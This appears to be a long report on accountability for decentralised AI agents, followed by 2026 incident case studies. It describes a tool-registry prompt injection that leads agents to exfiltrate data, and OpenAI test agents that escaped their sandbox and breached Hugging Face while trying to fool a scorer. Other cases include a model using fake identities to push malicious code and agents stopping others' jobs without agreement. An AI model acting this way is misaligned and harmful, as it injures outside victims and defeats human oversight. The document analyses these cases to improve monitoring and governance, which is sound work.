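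Agents also pass work to other agents, and each should pass on less authority than it has. An agent that may spend $500 might give a helper a limit of $50. A central server can issue the token that grants this lower limit, which takes time but lets someone cancel it later. The agent can also make the token itself without contacting anybody, but the token is then hard to cancel.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* includes "traceable identity" among its ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Tomašev and colleagues would require a verified legal owner for every agent that enters their market, including agents that other agents create. Self-hosted agents are the difficult case. South and colleagues point out that an organisation running its own agents can use its own identity system to bind them to its staff. This helps the organisation, but an outsider,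 such as a hotel abroad, has no reason to trust a name that an unknown operator has issued to itself.

Finding an agent's owner doesn't settle who was at fault. Reid and colleagues separate who authorised an agent from which agent caused the outcome, and some harms result from many reasonable actions, none of them decisive.

Binding would also have done little in the invented case of hotel D, where an agent found a leaked password and used it to delete bookings. D's records would show the employee whose password the agent used. Binding would have helped only if D had required more than a password from everyone who logs in.

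### Revocation

Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 partway through a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The company's only remedy is the marketplace's dispute process. Checking the limit again before the final commitment would have prevented the mistake, and a company can require this of its own agents.

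Cancelling a credential that strangers rely on is harder. No central provider is in contact with everyone who might check it, so there is no reliable way to tell them all that it has been cancelled. South's white paper calls the problem "largely unsolved". The common workaround is to issue credentials that expire quickly, but this works poorly for long-running agents, which must keep renewing them.

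Even a short lifetime gives an agent plenty of time. One of South's scenarios has an advertising agent making hundreds of changes within seconds. At 20 actions a second, an agent whose credential is good for another five minutes can take 6,000 more. South therefore suggests limiting the number of actions as well, so that a credential good for 100 actions allows at most 100 mistakes. (One may be enough to delete a database.)

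Organisations can warn each other faster if they agree to exchange warnings. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, for example, can send connected organisations notice of a cancelled credential almost at once. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey from November, describes a scheme called VERA for agents that several parties share. Access to a shared agent continues as long as at least one independent line of authorisation remains valid. This keeps one customer's cancellation from cutting off the others, but it also means that one worried customer cannot stop a dangerous shared agent. The scheme also depends on an up-to-date map of who has authorised whom.

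Revoking an agent's credential stops other people's systems from accepting it, but the agent keeps running until somebody shuts it down. Any helpers it has started may run even longer. Reid and colleagues recommend that each agent pass a shutdown signal to every helper it has started, with a time limit to end any helper the signal misses.

### Signed tools and vetted registries

Agents find many of their tools in registries, public lists that anyone's agent can search. An agent and a tool that are matched this way usually have not interacted before. Reid and colleagues work through an attack on a tool server that many agents rely on.

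Without safeguards, an attacker could submit a routine-looking update to one of the tools, or break into the server, and add hidden instructions to the tool's answers. These might tell an agent to send a copy of whatever it is working on to an outside address. The tool would still return correct data, so its users would notice nothing. Some agents would obey the instructions, and others would pass them on when summarising the answer for an agent at a partner organisation. Within hours, agents at dozens of organisations could be following them.

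With safeguards, the attack can fail at several points. Each tool's publisher signs its releases, so an agent can check where a tool came from before using it. The registry's operator vets tools, and can withdraw a bad one and tell its users quickly. The agents treat whatever a tool returns as data, and remove or quarantine anything that looks like an instruction. They also log the answers so investigators can retrace the path later.

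The safeguards do not all stop the same attacks. A signature exposes a file swapped in by an intruder who lacks the publisher's key. It does not help when the publisher has unknowingly signed a malicious update, or when the tool runs on someone else's server and the agent sees only its answers. Vetting could catch the malicious update if reviewers can keep up, but they may soon fall behind. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which the share of MCP servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% to 62% in a year. Treating answers as data works against both kinds of attack, but the filters that do this miss some hidden instructions.

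Withdrawal depends on someone noticing the problem and reporting it to the registry. Each organisation sees only a small oddity in its own records, so the volunteer's dilemma applies here too, and better signatures don't solve it.

### Reputation records and false identities

An agent that cannot verify an unfamiliar agent can still check how that agent's past dealings went. Reid and colleagues describe an early attempt at this, Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which is building a registry of agents spread across many operators. The registry would record each agent's accuracy, punctuality and number of incidents. Because the agents report on one another, their owners can inflate the scores.

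The easiest way to do so is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. Suppose five honest parties deal with an agent and rate it badly. Its owner then registers 45 false identities that all rate it well, so 90% of the ratings are good. If the registry can trace all 45 to one owner and count that owner once, only one rating in six is good. The next table shows what happens when the registry traces only some of them.

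| False identities traced to the owner | Good ratings counted | Bad ratings | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| 30 | 16 | 5 | 76% |
| 40 | 6 | 5 | 55% |
| 42 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| 45 | 1 | 5 | 17% |

Tracing has to be almost complete to be useful. Even if a registry finds 40 of the 45, the agent still has mostly good ratings.

The means for such attacks exist. Reuters reported in *New report raises concerns over safeguards for advanced AI agents* (2026) that an agent created fake online identities to get into secure systems during British government tests. Reid and colleagues note that researchers could connect the 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, to only about 17,000 people.

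Counting owners instead of agents introduces its own errors. A hospital group whose 45 agents each had a separate bad experience would count only once. Attackers can also hijack agents belonging to 45 innocent owners, and those ratings would count 45 times.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring agents to put down a deposit before taking on high-stakes work. An agent loses the deposit if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently. A registry could also require a deposit from anyone who leaves a rating, so someone posting ratings under 45 identities would need 45 deposits. However, a wealthy attacker could still afford this, and the requirement might shut out small honest businesses.

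Reputation records can also mislead when nobody is attacking the system. Language models that summarise ratings tend to give praise more weight than criticism, so Reid and colleagues want registries to reward negative reports. As of August 2026, they knew of no working system that both resisted Sybil attacks and corrected for this bias.

### Tamper-resistant logs

Investigators need records that nobody has secretly edited. The standard technique gives each log entry a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. Changing entry 40 therefore changes its fingerprint and every later one. The log's owner could still hide the change by recalculating all of those fingerprints, unless an outsider holds a copy of the latest one from before the change.

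Tomašev and colleagues propose one such log for their entire market. Reid and colleagues describe a version for organisations that share an environment but not a computer system. Each organisation keeps and signs a record of its own agents' actions, and a shared identity system lets investigators join the records. Most of the technology exists, but there is not yet agreement on a common format or on who may read the combined record.

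Signing a record commits an organisation to its account of events, but the account can still be false or incomplete. Fingerprints also cannot restore deleted records. If travel agency C had lodged its log's fingerprints elsewhere and then cancelled its server, the hotel could prove that a log had existed but not what it contained. Investigators would need a second copy of the log, outside C's control, and businesses resist this because logs can contain customers' data and commercial secrets.

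A complete log may also become hard to read. Reid and colleagues warn that agents working together for a long time could drift from ordinary language into shorthand that people can't understand. One safeguard is to require a plain-language explanation with every handover between agents, although the explanation may not give the real reason for the action.

### Monitoring whole populations of agents

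Some failures do not show up in any single organisation's log. Suppose several shops use agents to set prices, and each agent learns that rivals match its price cuts and follow its price rises. Prices can settle at a high level without the agents exchanging a message. Each shop's records look normal, but the marketplace operator, who sees all the prices, could notice the pattern.

Tomašev and colleagues want monitors to map which agents interact with each other. They are concerned that a network of specialised agents might together reach a general intelligence that no single member has. One sign would be a stable cluster of agents that exchange large amounts of information, and another would be groups that routinely complete tasks no member could do alone. They present this monitoring as preparation for a future network far larger than today's.

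The method needs someone who can see the network. A marketplace operator can see it, but an open environment has no intermediary between the agents. Reid and colleagues describe the alternatives, in which volunteers pool partial records, as early-stage.

Suppose that a third of agents belong to organisations that volunteer their records to a shared monitor, and that agents meet at random. The monitor would have records from at least one side for five meetings in nine (56%), and from both sides for one in nine. In practice, agents don't meet at random, and owners with something to hide would not volunteer. If those owners' agents dealt mainly with each other, the monitor could see most of the network and still miss almost all the dealings that mattered.

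### Circuit breakers that span platforms

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers because automated trading can move faster than people can respond. Algorithmic trading contributed to the "flash crash" of May 2010, in which American shares temporarily lost roughly $1 trillion in value.

For agents, Tomašev and colleagues propose several levels of response. If transactions between agents rose suddenly, or one group seized an unusual share of resources, the system might first raise fees or impose a speed limit for the agents involved. In the worst case, it would pause all non-essential activity. The system would also refer every halt to analysts, so the circuit breaker would double as an escalation rule. Full activity would resume only once the analysts had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

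Limits are hard to set because a low one stops harmless activity and a high one takes effect too late. Reid and colleagues advise keeping the exact triggers secret so that agents cannot learn to stay just below them. But a business that loses a day's orders to a halt will want to know which rule it broke. Someone also has to decide in advance which services are essential, or a pause that begins with shopping agents could also stop a hospital's agents.

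A platform can halt the agents on its own machines today, but no mechanism exists to halt a failure that spreads across several platforms. If only one platform stops, agents can continue through the others. Undoing the damage is also hard, because copies of a bad tool may remain in registries that no single operator runs.

### The missing institutions

Most of these parts have no organisation to run them. Reid and colleagues compare the missing issuer of agent credentials to Let's Encrypt, which gives websites the certificates they need for encrypted connections. Certificates became nearly universal after Let's Encrypt began issuing them free and automatically. No equivalent exists for agents, and no single party has the standing or the funding to create one. Reid and colleagues think a government-funded standards body might be best placed to do so, but none had started by August 2026.

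Issuing credentials to agents would be harder than what Let's Encrypt does. Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a web address, which a computer can do in seconds. An issuer of agent credentials would have to establish that a real person or company stands behind the agent, which usually involves official documents or a check that someone else has already made. Free, automatic credentials would be easy to provide for agents that already belong to a verified company, but much harder for agents run by individuals using downloaded models, which are the ones that most lack an identity now.

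A halt across platforms would require a forum where operators can reach one another and agree on who does what. Conventional cybersecurity has emergency response teams that coordinate this way. The operators of agent platforms, tool registries and identity services have no such forum.

Operators also lack clear legal protection. An operator who stops thousands of agents on a false alarm could face claims from businesses that lost orders, and Reid and colleagues find it unclear what protection the operator would have. A safe harbour for people who report incidents would not be enough, because a halt can seriously harm bystanders in a way that a report does not. Without protection, each operator's cautious choice is to wait for another to act. A law could protect operators who follow a published procedure and provide compensation for businesses they stop by mistake.

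### Traceability, privacy and a possible new gatekeeper

Every part that makes agents easier to trace also makes it easier to watch their users. South and colleagues acknowledge that, in their own design, an identity provider that handles each login can see which services a person's agents visit and use this to build a profile of the person. They call the provider "a potential single point of surveillance". Verifiable credentials reduce the problem, because a website can check one without contacting the provider, and the agent can share just the facts the website needs.

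Privacy of this kind can conflict with the defence against Sybil attacks, which requires knowing that 45 agents have the same owner. One compromise is to give each owner a different pseudonym at every marketplace. A marketplace could then see that the 45 agents share an owner without learning who the owner is. But two marketplaces could not tell that they were dealing with the same owner, so a pattern spread across both would stay hidden unless someone had the power to identify the owners behind the pseudonyms.

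An issuer that everyone trusted could also become powerful. If most websites required agents to have its credential, it could shut an operator out of much of the internet by declining to issue one. South's white paper foresees a two-tier web, in which trusted agents get access and anonymous ones face restrictions. The issuer would be closer to a full gatekeeper than any existing body, though agents could still run without its approval and use any service that didn't ask for a credential. Small developers and people who need anonymity would have the most to lose.

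Having several issuers would limit the power of each but weaken protection against false identities. If six issuers did not compare their records, one owner could obtain an identity from each and outvote the five honest parties in the earlier example. If they did compare records, they would together hold the central list of owners that dividing the work was meant to avoid. Cryptographic methods for proving a fact without revealing the data behind it might let issuers detect duplicates without building such a list, but South's white paper describes fitting these methods to existing identity standards and regulations as a significant challenge.

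## Experiments with groups of people and groups of AI agents

Even if the missing institutions existed, independent parties might not use them well. Researchers can test this on a small scale by giving a group a shared problem, changing one rule and comparing the results. They have done this with people for decades and, more recently, with AI agents.

### People who share a resource

Political theorists often assume that people cannot commit themselves to sharing a resource unless an outside authority enforces the agreement. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested this assumption in the laboratory. Groups of eight students divided tokens between two markets over 20 to 30 rounds. The safe market always paid 5 cents a token. The shared market worked like a fishery, where every extra boat reduces everybody's catch.

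If the group put *X* tokens in total into the shared market, each of those tokens earned 23 − *X*/4 cents. The group earned most when *X* was 36, and each shared token then earned 14 cents. But a player who already had four tokens in the shared market could gain almost 13 cents by adding a fifth, compared with 5 cents for putting it in the safe market. The fifth token cost the other seven players 8 cents in total. Every player had the same incentive, so game theory predicts that the total will rise to 64. With ten tokens each, players would then earn 66 cents a round, instead of the 91 cents they would earn with a total of 36.

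The experimenters varied the rules. In some versions they gave players 25 tokens a round, which made overuse more tempting. The table shows how much of the possible gain over the safe market each arrangement achieved.

| Rules | Tokens per player | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion | 10 | 37% |
| No discussion | 25 | −3% |
| Discussion before every round | 10 | Nearly 100% |
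| Discussion before every round | 25 | 62% |
| Fines, no discussion | 25 | 39%, before the cost of fining |
| One discussion, then fines | 25 | 85% (69% after the cost of fining) |
| Group agreed on its own fines | 25 | 93% (90% after fines) |
| Group did not agree on fines | 25 | 56% |

Players who could talk to each other worked out a fair total, mostly kept to it, and scolded the unknown culprit when the total came out too high. In theory, discussion should have made no difference, because nobody could enforce a promise. Fines without discussion were nearly useless, because a player had to pay a fee to fine somebody, and the fees and fines together used up everything the group gained from better behaviour. Some players also seem to have fined restrained neighbours out of revenge. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reports a similar result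 from another experiment, in which players steered avatars around a screen to collect tokens.

The 90% figure, which Elinor Ostrom singled out in her Nobel lecture as the best result of the series, should be treated with caution. Only six groups had the chance to write their own rules, and four did. Those four may have been more cooperative to begin with, in which case the figure overstates the effect of the rules.

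Ostrom also described experiments with people who depend on real forests. In five Colombian villages, players discussed how much to harvest. In five others, the experimenters imposed the ideal limit, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round and a private penalty. Players under the imposed rule harvested more than players who had talked. A distant AI authority that issues a rule and rarely inspects could have the same problem, though neighbours in a village have far more reason to keep their word than strangers who run agents on different continents. Ostrom thought the pessimistic theory was roughly right for people who can't communicate and don't know one another's reputations. Many parties in an open environment are in that position.

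### A team in which nobody checks the whole

In these games, players could see the total after every round, so everyone knew when something had gone wrong. Teams of AI agents often don't realise that something has gone wrong. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why models that behave carefully alone are less careful in a team.

Their main task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A missed case is fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the finished program showed which goal its builders had put first. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so treating only the 27 needed to reach 95% would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

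In one arrangement, a single agent wrote the program. In the other, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents that could not message each other. All nine ran on the same model. The researchers repeated the experiment with five of Anthropic's models, about 30 times for each arrangement.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and between 1 and 5 points for the two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. Safety tests on a single agent are therefore a poor guide to how a team of the same agents will behave, and so are tests of that team on a different task.

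To find the cause, the researchers had another model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had run the complete program on real data, noticed that patients would die, and tried to fix the problem. Mythos Preview teams did each of these less often than the single agent. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher on average, but only 4 points higher when the researchers controlled for the three behaviours. They call the problem diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each coder completed its own part and treated the safety of the whole program as someone else's job.

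The statistics are suggestive, but something else could have caused both the missing checks and the bad programs. The model reading the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which may have biased its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation. The explanation was weaker for the news task, where the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

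The researchers tried many remedies. On the sepsis task they had these effects:

| Change to the team | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| A group chat for all nine agents | Narrowed it with two models |
| Review of each part, with or without a safety focus | Did not close it |
| Every coder told that it is personally responsible for safety | Did not close it |
| Coders required to escalate safety concerns to the manager | Did not close it |
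| Manager writes a safety specification for everyone | Helped modestly and unevenly |
| One coder named safety lead, with power to change any file | Worked with three models, unevenly with two |
| Safety lead and specification together | Closed it with every model |

The most instructive result for oversight is that the escalation rule failed. It required team members to pass on concerns, but often nobody had run the finished program, so nobody had found a problem to report. Making everyone responsible also failed, which is broadly consistent with the volunteer's dilemma. The named lead had a reason to check the whole program and the authority to fix it.

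The specification seems to have worked by making the coders' individual decisions more cautious. It did not make them test the program more often. A shared safety standard for AI could have the same weakness, improving each company's component without leading anyone to examine what the components do together.

Srinivasan and colleagues repeated the test on consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With the older model Opus 4.1, adding an ethics lead from outside the normal chain of command raised the team's ethics score above the single agent's. Most of the newer models showed a smaller gap between teams and single agents on this task, so an ethics lead had less to correct.

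### One agent for each user

Those teams worked for one employer with one set of goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator serving everyone with a separate agent for each user, which is closer to decentralised AI. It used 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. Even when the separate agents could talk to each other, they did worse than the coordinator in all four settings, though not with every model in every version.

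The largest failure came when the agents of 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Anthropic's Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, the separate agents 30%, and agents that could not communicate only 7%. Many agents never acted. With another Anthropic model, Sonnet 5, the share that acted fell from 66% in teams of four (about 2.6 agents) to 10% in teams of sixteen (about 1.6 agents). With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, the number of active agents went from about 3.3 to 4. So quadrupling the team hardly changed how many agents acted. This loosely resembles the steady number of reports in the volunteer's dilemma, but the larger teams faced different scenarios and every agent also had its own jobs to run.

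The OpenAI and Alibaba models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without agreement about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Another AI model judged whether there had been agreement, and nobody checked its judgements against human ones. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Similarly, in containment, a stranger who shuts down someone else's agent might help the group but have no right to do it.

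In the clinic setting, callers' agents had to book urgent patients into a full calendar, and the facts about a patient were sometimes spread across several calls. Opus 5's separate agents succeeded for 70% of these patients, compared with 85% for its coordinator. In 80% of the failures, the patient had no appointment even though some agent had every relevant fact by the end. With four of the five models, agents that could not message each other did at least as well as those that could, apparently because all of them could read and write shared patient notes.

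The last setting involved group food orders and travel bookings in which one user made a specific request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honored the request about twice as often as the separate agents did. In 94–99% of completed runs, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in its working text before ordering in only 47–67% of those runs. An incident alert could fail in the same way if the sender recorded a successful notification but the recipient acted without having read it.

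Paliskara and colleagues then looked for remedies, and found a different one for each setting.

| Setting | What helped | Role of a lead |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | An extra agent with no jobs of its own, directing the others | Helped at every team size |
| Queue of software changes | Telling every agent the order of priority | Helped, but was not needed |
| Clinic | Written instructions to book the same day and act on what other callers say | None used |
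| Group orders and bookings | A server that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages | Made almost no difference |

The clinic instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from 71% to 95% across all scenarios, compared with 84% for the coordinator. The researchers also reran failed attempts at the group orders with Opus 5. A plain rerun honoured the request 46% of the time, compared with 47% when only a lead could check out and 73% with the server's check.

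### Agents that choose their own leaders

All these experiments fixed who led and who followed. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues let agents decide this themselves. They simulated their model, in which groups share a cost under a leader who can cheat them, with thirty agents running OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna model. Each agent could stay independent or join a group. They ran five pairs of simulations. In each pair, one simulation began with a single leader over all thirty agents and the other with every agent independent. Each simulation lasted 20 periods of five rounds.

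Competing centres appeared in all ten runs. At least two groups within the theory's range of three to seven members coexisted in 117 of the 200 periods. But the groups were unstable. Some grew to 14 members before breaking up, and no run kept competing centres for more than ten periods in a row.

Competition did little to help ordinary members. When agents started out independent, leaders took 92% of the savings from sharing costs. When agents started under one leader, leaders took 104%, which left members as a group worse off than if they had all stayed alone. After the first period, leaders exploited members in 42% of possible cases when agents had started independent and 53% when they had started under one leader. Starting with dispersed authority was better, but not by enough to recommend it as a safeguard on its own.

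Exploited members in the simulations always found out and left, so the simulations do not show what happens when monitoring takes resources or is unreliable. The underlying theory does give an answer. Let *α* be the chance that a member notices the exploitation and leaves. With the values used in the simulations, the threat of members leaving can restrain the leader of a group of *m* only if *m*(*m* − 1) is at most about 48.5*α*. If *α* falls from 1 to 0.5, the largest group in which this works shrinks from seven members to five. If *α* is below about 1/8, the threat cannot restrain the leader of any group large enough to be worth joining.

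Experiments with Chilean fishers, cited by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, fit this pattern. When monitoring was cheap, the fishers frequently formed one group containing everyone. Without monitoring, they formed many more, much smaller groups. Cheaper monitoring of AI agents could therefore make large shared bodies safer to join but also leave fewer independent bodies.

### Similar models and false agreement

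Several centres are a better check on error if they don't all make the same mistakes. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol, a larger OpenAI model, 1,988 decisions that Luna had faced as a leader. Luna began exploiting further members in 32% of them and Sol in 42%, and the two made the same choice 66% of the time. Two unrelated decision-makers with those rates would agree about 53% of the time by chance, so the models shared some tendencies but were far from interchangeable. In cases where only Sol chose to exploit, Luna's written explanations focused on the lasting harm from losing members, while Sol's predicted that it would replace them.

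Agents can also agree on the basis of false information. In the group-order experiments, Paliskara and colleagues found at least one invented claim about a person in 58% of Opus 5 runs and 53% of Sonnet 5 runs. They did not establish that these claims caused the bad outcomes. Investigators should still be wary of treating several agents' matching accounts as independent confirmation, because one agent may have invented a detail that the others repeated.

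Groups can also fail through shared caution. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes agents that leave capacity idle even when they have evidence that more is available. Sharing the evidence instead of withholding it had no consistent effect. For one model, the average change ranged from about 3.5 more jobs to about one fewer, depending on the set-up.

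### Does a decentralised system need local leaders?

The sepsis results suggest that each organisation in a decentralised system should have a safety lead, a person or agent who must examine everything that organisation runs and can change any part of it. This would be a local hierarchy, with no body above all the organisations. This arrangement also fits the criterion of control.

But the lead in that experiment could edit every file because one operator owned them all. Reid and colleagues call this arrangement singular governance. No one could grant equivalent powers over agents belonging to a dozen companies. In the invented hotel case, a safety lead at the travel agency might have read the log and found the deleted bookings, but would have had no way of knowing about the eleven other hotels.

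There is also a good case against having leaders. In *Worse Together*, results improved without a leader in three of the four settings, and the student groups that did best had no leader. When Mukhopadhyay and colleagues let agents become leaders, those leaders kept most of the benefits. On this reading, independent parties need clear common procedures more than they need a leader.

The researchers watched the clinic agents fail, worked out why, and gave every agent procedures that addressed those failures, but no one in an open environment can rewrite every agent's instructions. The server that blocked checkout is more promising, because the owner of a shared server can impose such a check on every visiting agent, regardless of who owns the agent. Leads who only gave advice also helped in the computing-budget experiment, and independent organisations would find advice easier to accept than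 orders.

Together, the experiments support naming a responsible party where one organisation controls the whole system, and building checks into shared servers where no single organisation does. No experiment has yet tested whether a lead would work across organisations that distrust each other.

### Stakes, time and the motive to stay silent

The students played for cents, and no real patient depended on the sepsis programs. The sessions were also too short for reputations, grudges or slow decay to develop much. The students' sessions lasted two hours at most, while some of the irrigation systems Elinor Ostrom studied had survived for centuries. Longer tests with AI agents take a lot of computation. Running 74 of the *Worse Together* scenarios once with separate Opus 5 agents meant processing about 3.4 billion tokens, the small chunks of text that language models read and write.

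Srinivasan and colleagues used only Anthropic's models, and all the agents in a team ran on the same model. Agents from different companies might notice one another's mistakes more often, or they might coordinate even worse.

None of the AI agents risked a lawsuit, a lost customer or a regulator's fine by reporting a problem. The sepsis teams overlooked a deadly fault through inattention, which a named lead can remedy, and had nothing to gain by keeping quiet. But a company may conceal an incident deliberately, and the travel agency's safety lead would answer to an employer with a motive to do so. Researchers could test whether leads still speak up under that pressure by charging a team for every incident it reports.

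## Case reports: who detected the AI incidents of 2026 and who was told

Companies came under this kind of pressure in 2026, when AI agents being tested repeatedly entered or wrote to computer systems belonging to others. The developers had to decide whom to tell, and when, about events that were bound to embarrass them. Unlike the experiments, these incidents had real victims and real losses, but each happened only once and can't be rerun under a different rule.

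The best-documented incident is an intrusion into Hugging Face, the model-hosting site. Hugging Face, the developer and a group of outside investigators have all published accounts of it.

### Hugging Face: two investigations of one intrusion

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work offline and mostly alone, but they used flaws in shared software to contact one another and reach the internet. They then used leaked passwords and further flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems. Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved as intended, and they were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer.

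Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion. Its monitoring system uses a language model to separate real warnings from noise, and several warnings together revealed the intrusion, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The agents first extracted data from its production servers on Saturday 11 July, and the company cut them off on Monday 13 July. It also replaced the affected passwords and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. When it published its disclosure on 16 July, it knew that a system of autonomous agents had carried out the attack, but not whose they were or which model they ran on.

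Hugging Face's staff had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. They first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator studying an attack from an attacker. The staff then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on their own computers and finished in hours what they say would usually take days. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later reconstruction, which matched its own logs with logs from an outside sandbox (an isolated computer for running code) that the agents had used.

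OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for weeks. The table below draws on OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and the summary published with it, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What people at OpenAI noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Word did not reach the leaders of the July response |
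| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning of the research network | Responders traced it to the test and the message board; on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | An outage led responders to an unauthorised account and signs that someone had gained an administrator's powers | They took the service offline and closed the known flaw; tests resumed on 7 July |
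| 17 July | Staff learned of Hugging Face's disclosure | They asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts | Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored | They contacted Hugging Face |

OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance. They dealt with a software flaw, and agents were back on the internet on 8 July, a day after the tests resumed. In the sepsis experiment, the escalation rule failed because often nobody had found a problem to escalate. At OpenAI, staff had found the problem twice and the company could have stopped every agent involved, but the information did not reach the people who needed it. An outside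 authority that relied on those leaders for reports would not have learned of the problem either.

OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered on 20 July that they were investigating the same events. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face to get the leaked passwords replaced. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intrusion. The address of an internal OpenAI service and an outside storage account also appeared in both companies' evidence. OpenAI announced its role the next day.

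The match came from a request to change some passwords. OpenAI and Hugging Face had been in contact about the same intrusion three days earlier without realising that OpenAI's agents were behind it. Neither company says the report to law enforcement contributed to the match. Publishing early may not have been decisive either, since OpenAI would probably have called about the passwords anyway. It mattered more that Hugging Face had kept detailed evidence to compare with OpenAI's.

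Written summaries might not have been enough to show that OpenAI and Hugging Face were reporting the same attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* pointed out that the first public accounts described materially different attack paths. OpenAI described stolen passwords, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. OpenAI's August report includes both in a single sequence of events. An official who had received only the two summaries could reasonably have filed them as separate attacks. A body that matches reports would also need account names, network addresses and times.

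OpenAI now plans to define which behaviours its staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who may pause a system. It will also decide who coordinates notices to affected parties "where appropriate", which leaves OpenAI to judge when notice is appropriate.

### What the outside investigators could examine

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let researchers from the AI safety research groups METR and Redwood Research study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

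The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' unedited reasoning. At first they had only about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out this limitation in their drafts, and OpenAI gave them a much larger set. To check that set, they took 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the set included the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. Such tests can expose a monitor's blind spots, and few outside reviewers get the access to run them.

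OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which covered the models and their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. Fortune (2026) reported criticism that OpenAI had set the terms of its own review. The terms left out the message boards of May, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of its safeguards and the quality of its internal investigation. The investigators can therefore corroborate what the agents did. Who at OpenAI noticed what, and when, matters more for a study of oversight, but that account comes from OpenAI alone.

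The investigators also could not question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident, or search the company's systems themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, apart from a general description of the terms. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit.

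They also disclose that they worried, while negotiating the text, about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in. They stand by their findings, many of which are unflattering to OpenAI. But a monitor that needs the goodwill of the company it examines has a reason to be tactful, and readers cannot tell how much difference this made.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. They saw no sign that it had lied to them but couldn't rule this out. If monitors that share a model also share blind spots, an AI investigator could have the same problem when it shares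 a model with the agents it investigates.

### Tests run by outside organisations

Also in July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government laboratory, was testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI with their safeguards lowered. Anthropic's most advanced model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and, as Liu and Gold reported for CNN, used fake identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. The project's maintainer refused the code. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute had not told the models to avoid the internet. In early August, the institute was still unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

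The institute knew whose agent it was because it was running the agent itself. The maintainer did not have this advantage. The fake identities amounted to a small Sybil attack, which failed because the project's rules gave one person the final decision.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 4 August that two outside testers, the UK institute and a company called Irregular, had identified incidents involving its models. Willison (2026) quotes an account of the Irregular incident. Irregular had invented a target for a hacking exercise, but the target's name was also a real web address. The test was meant to be offline, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet, and the model broke into the real website.

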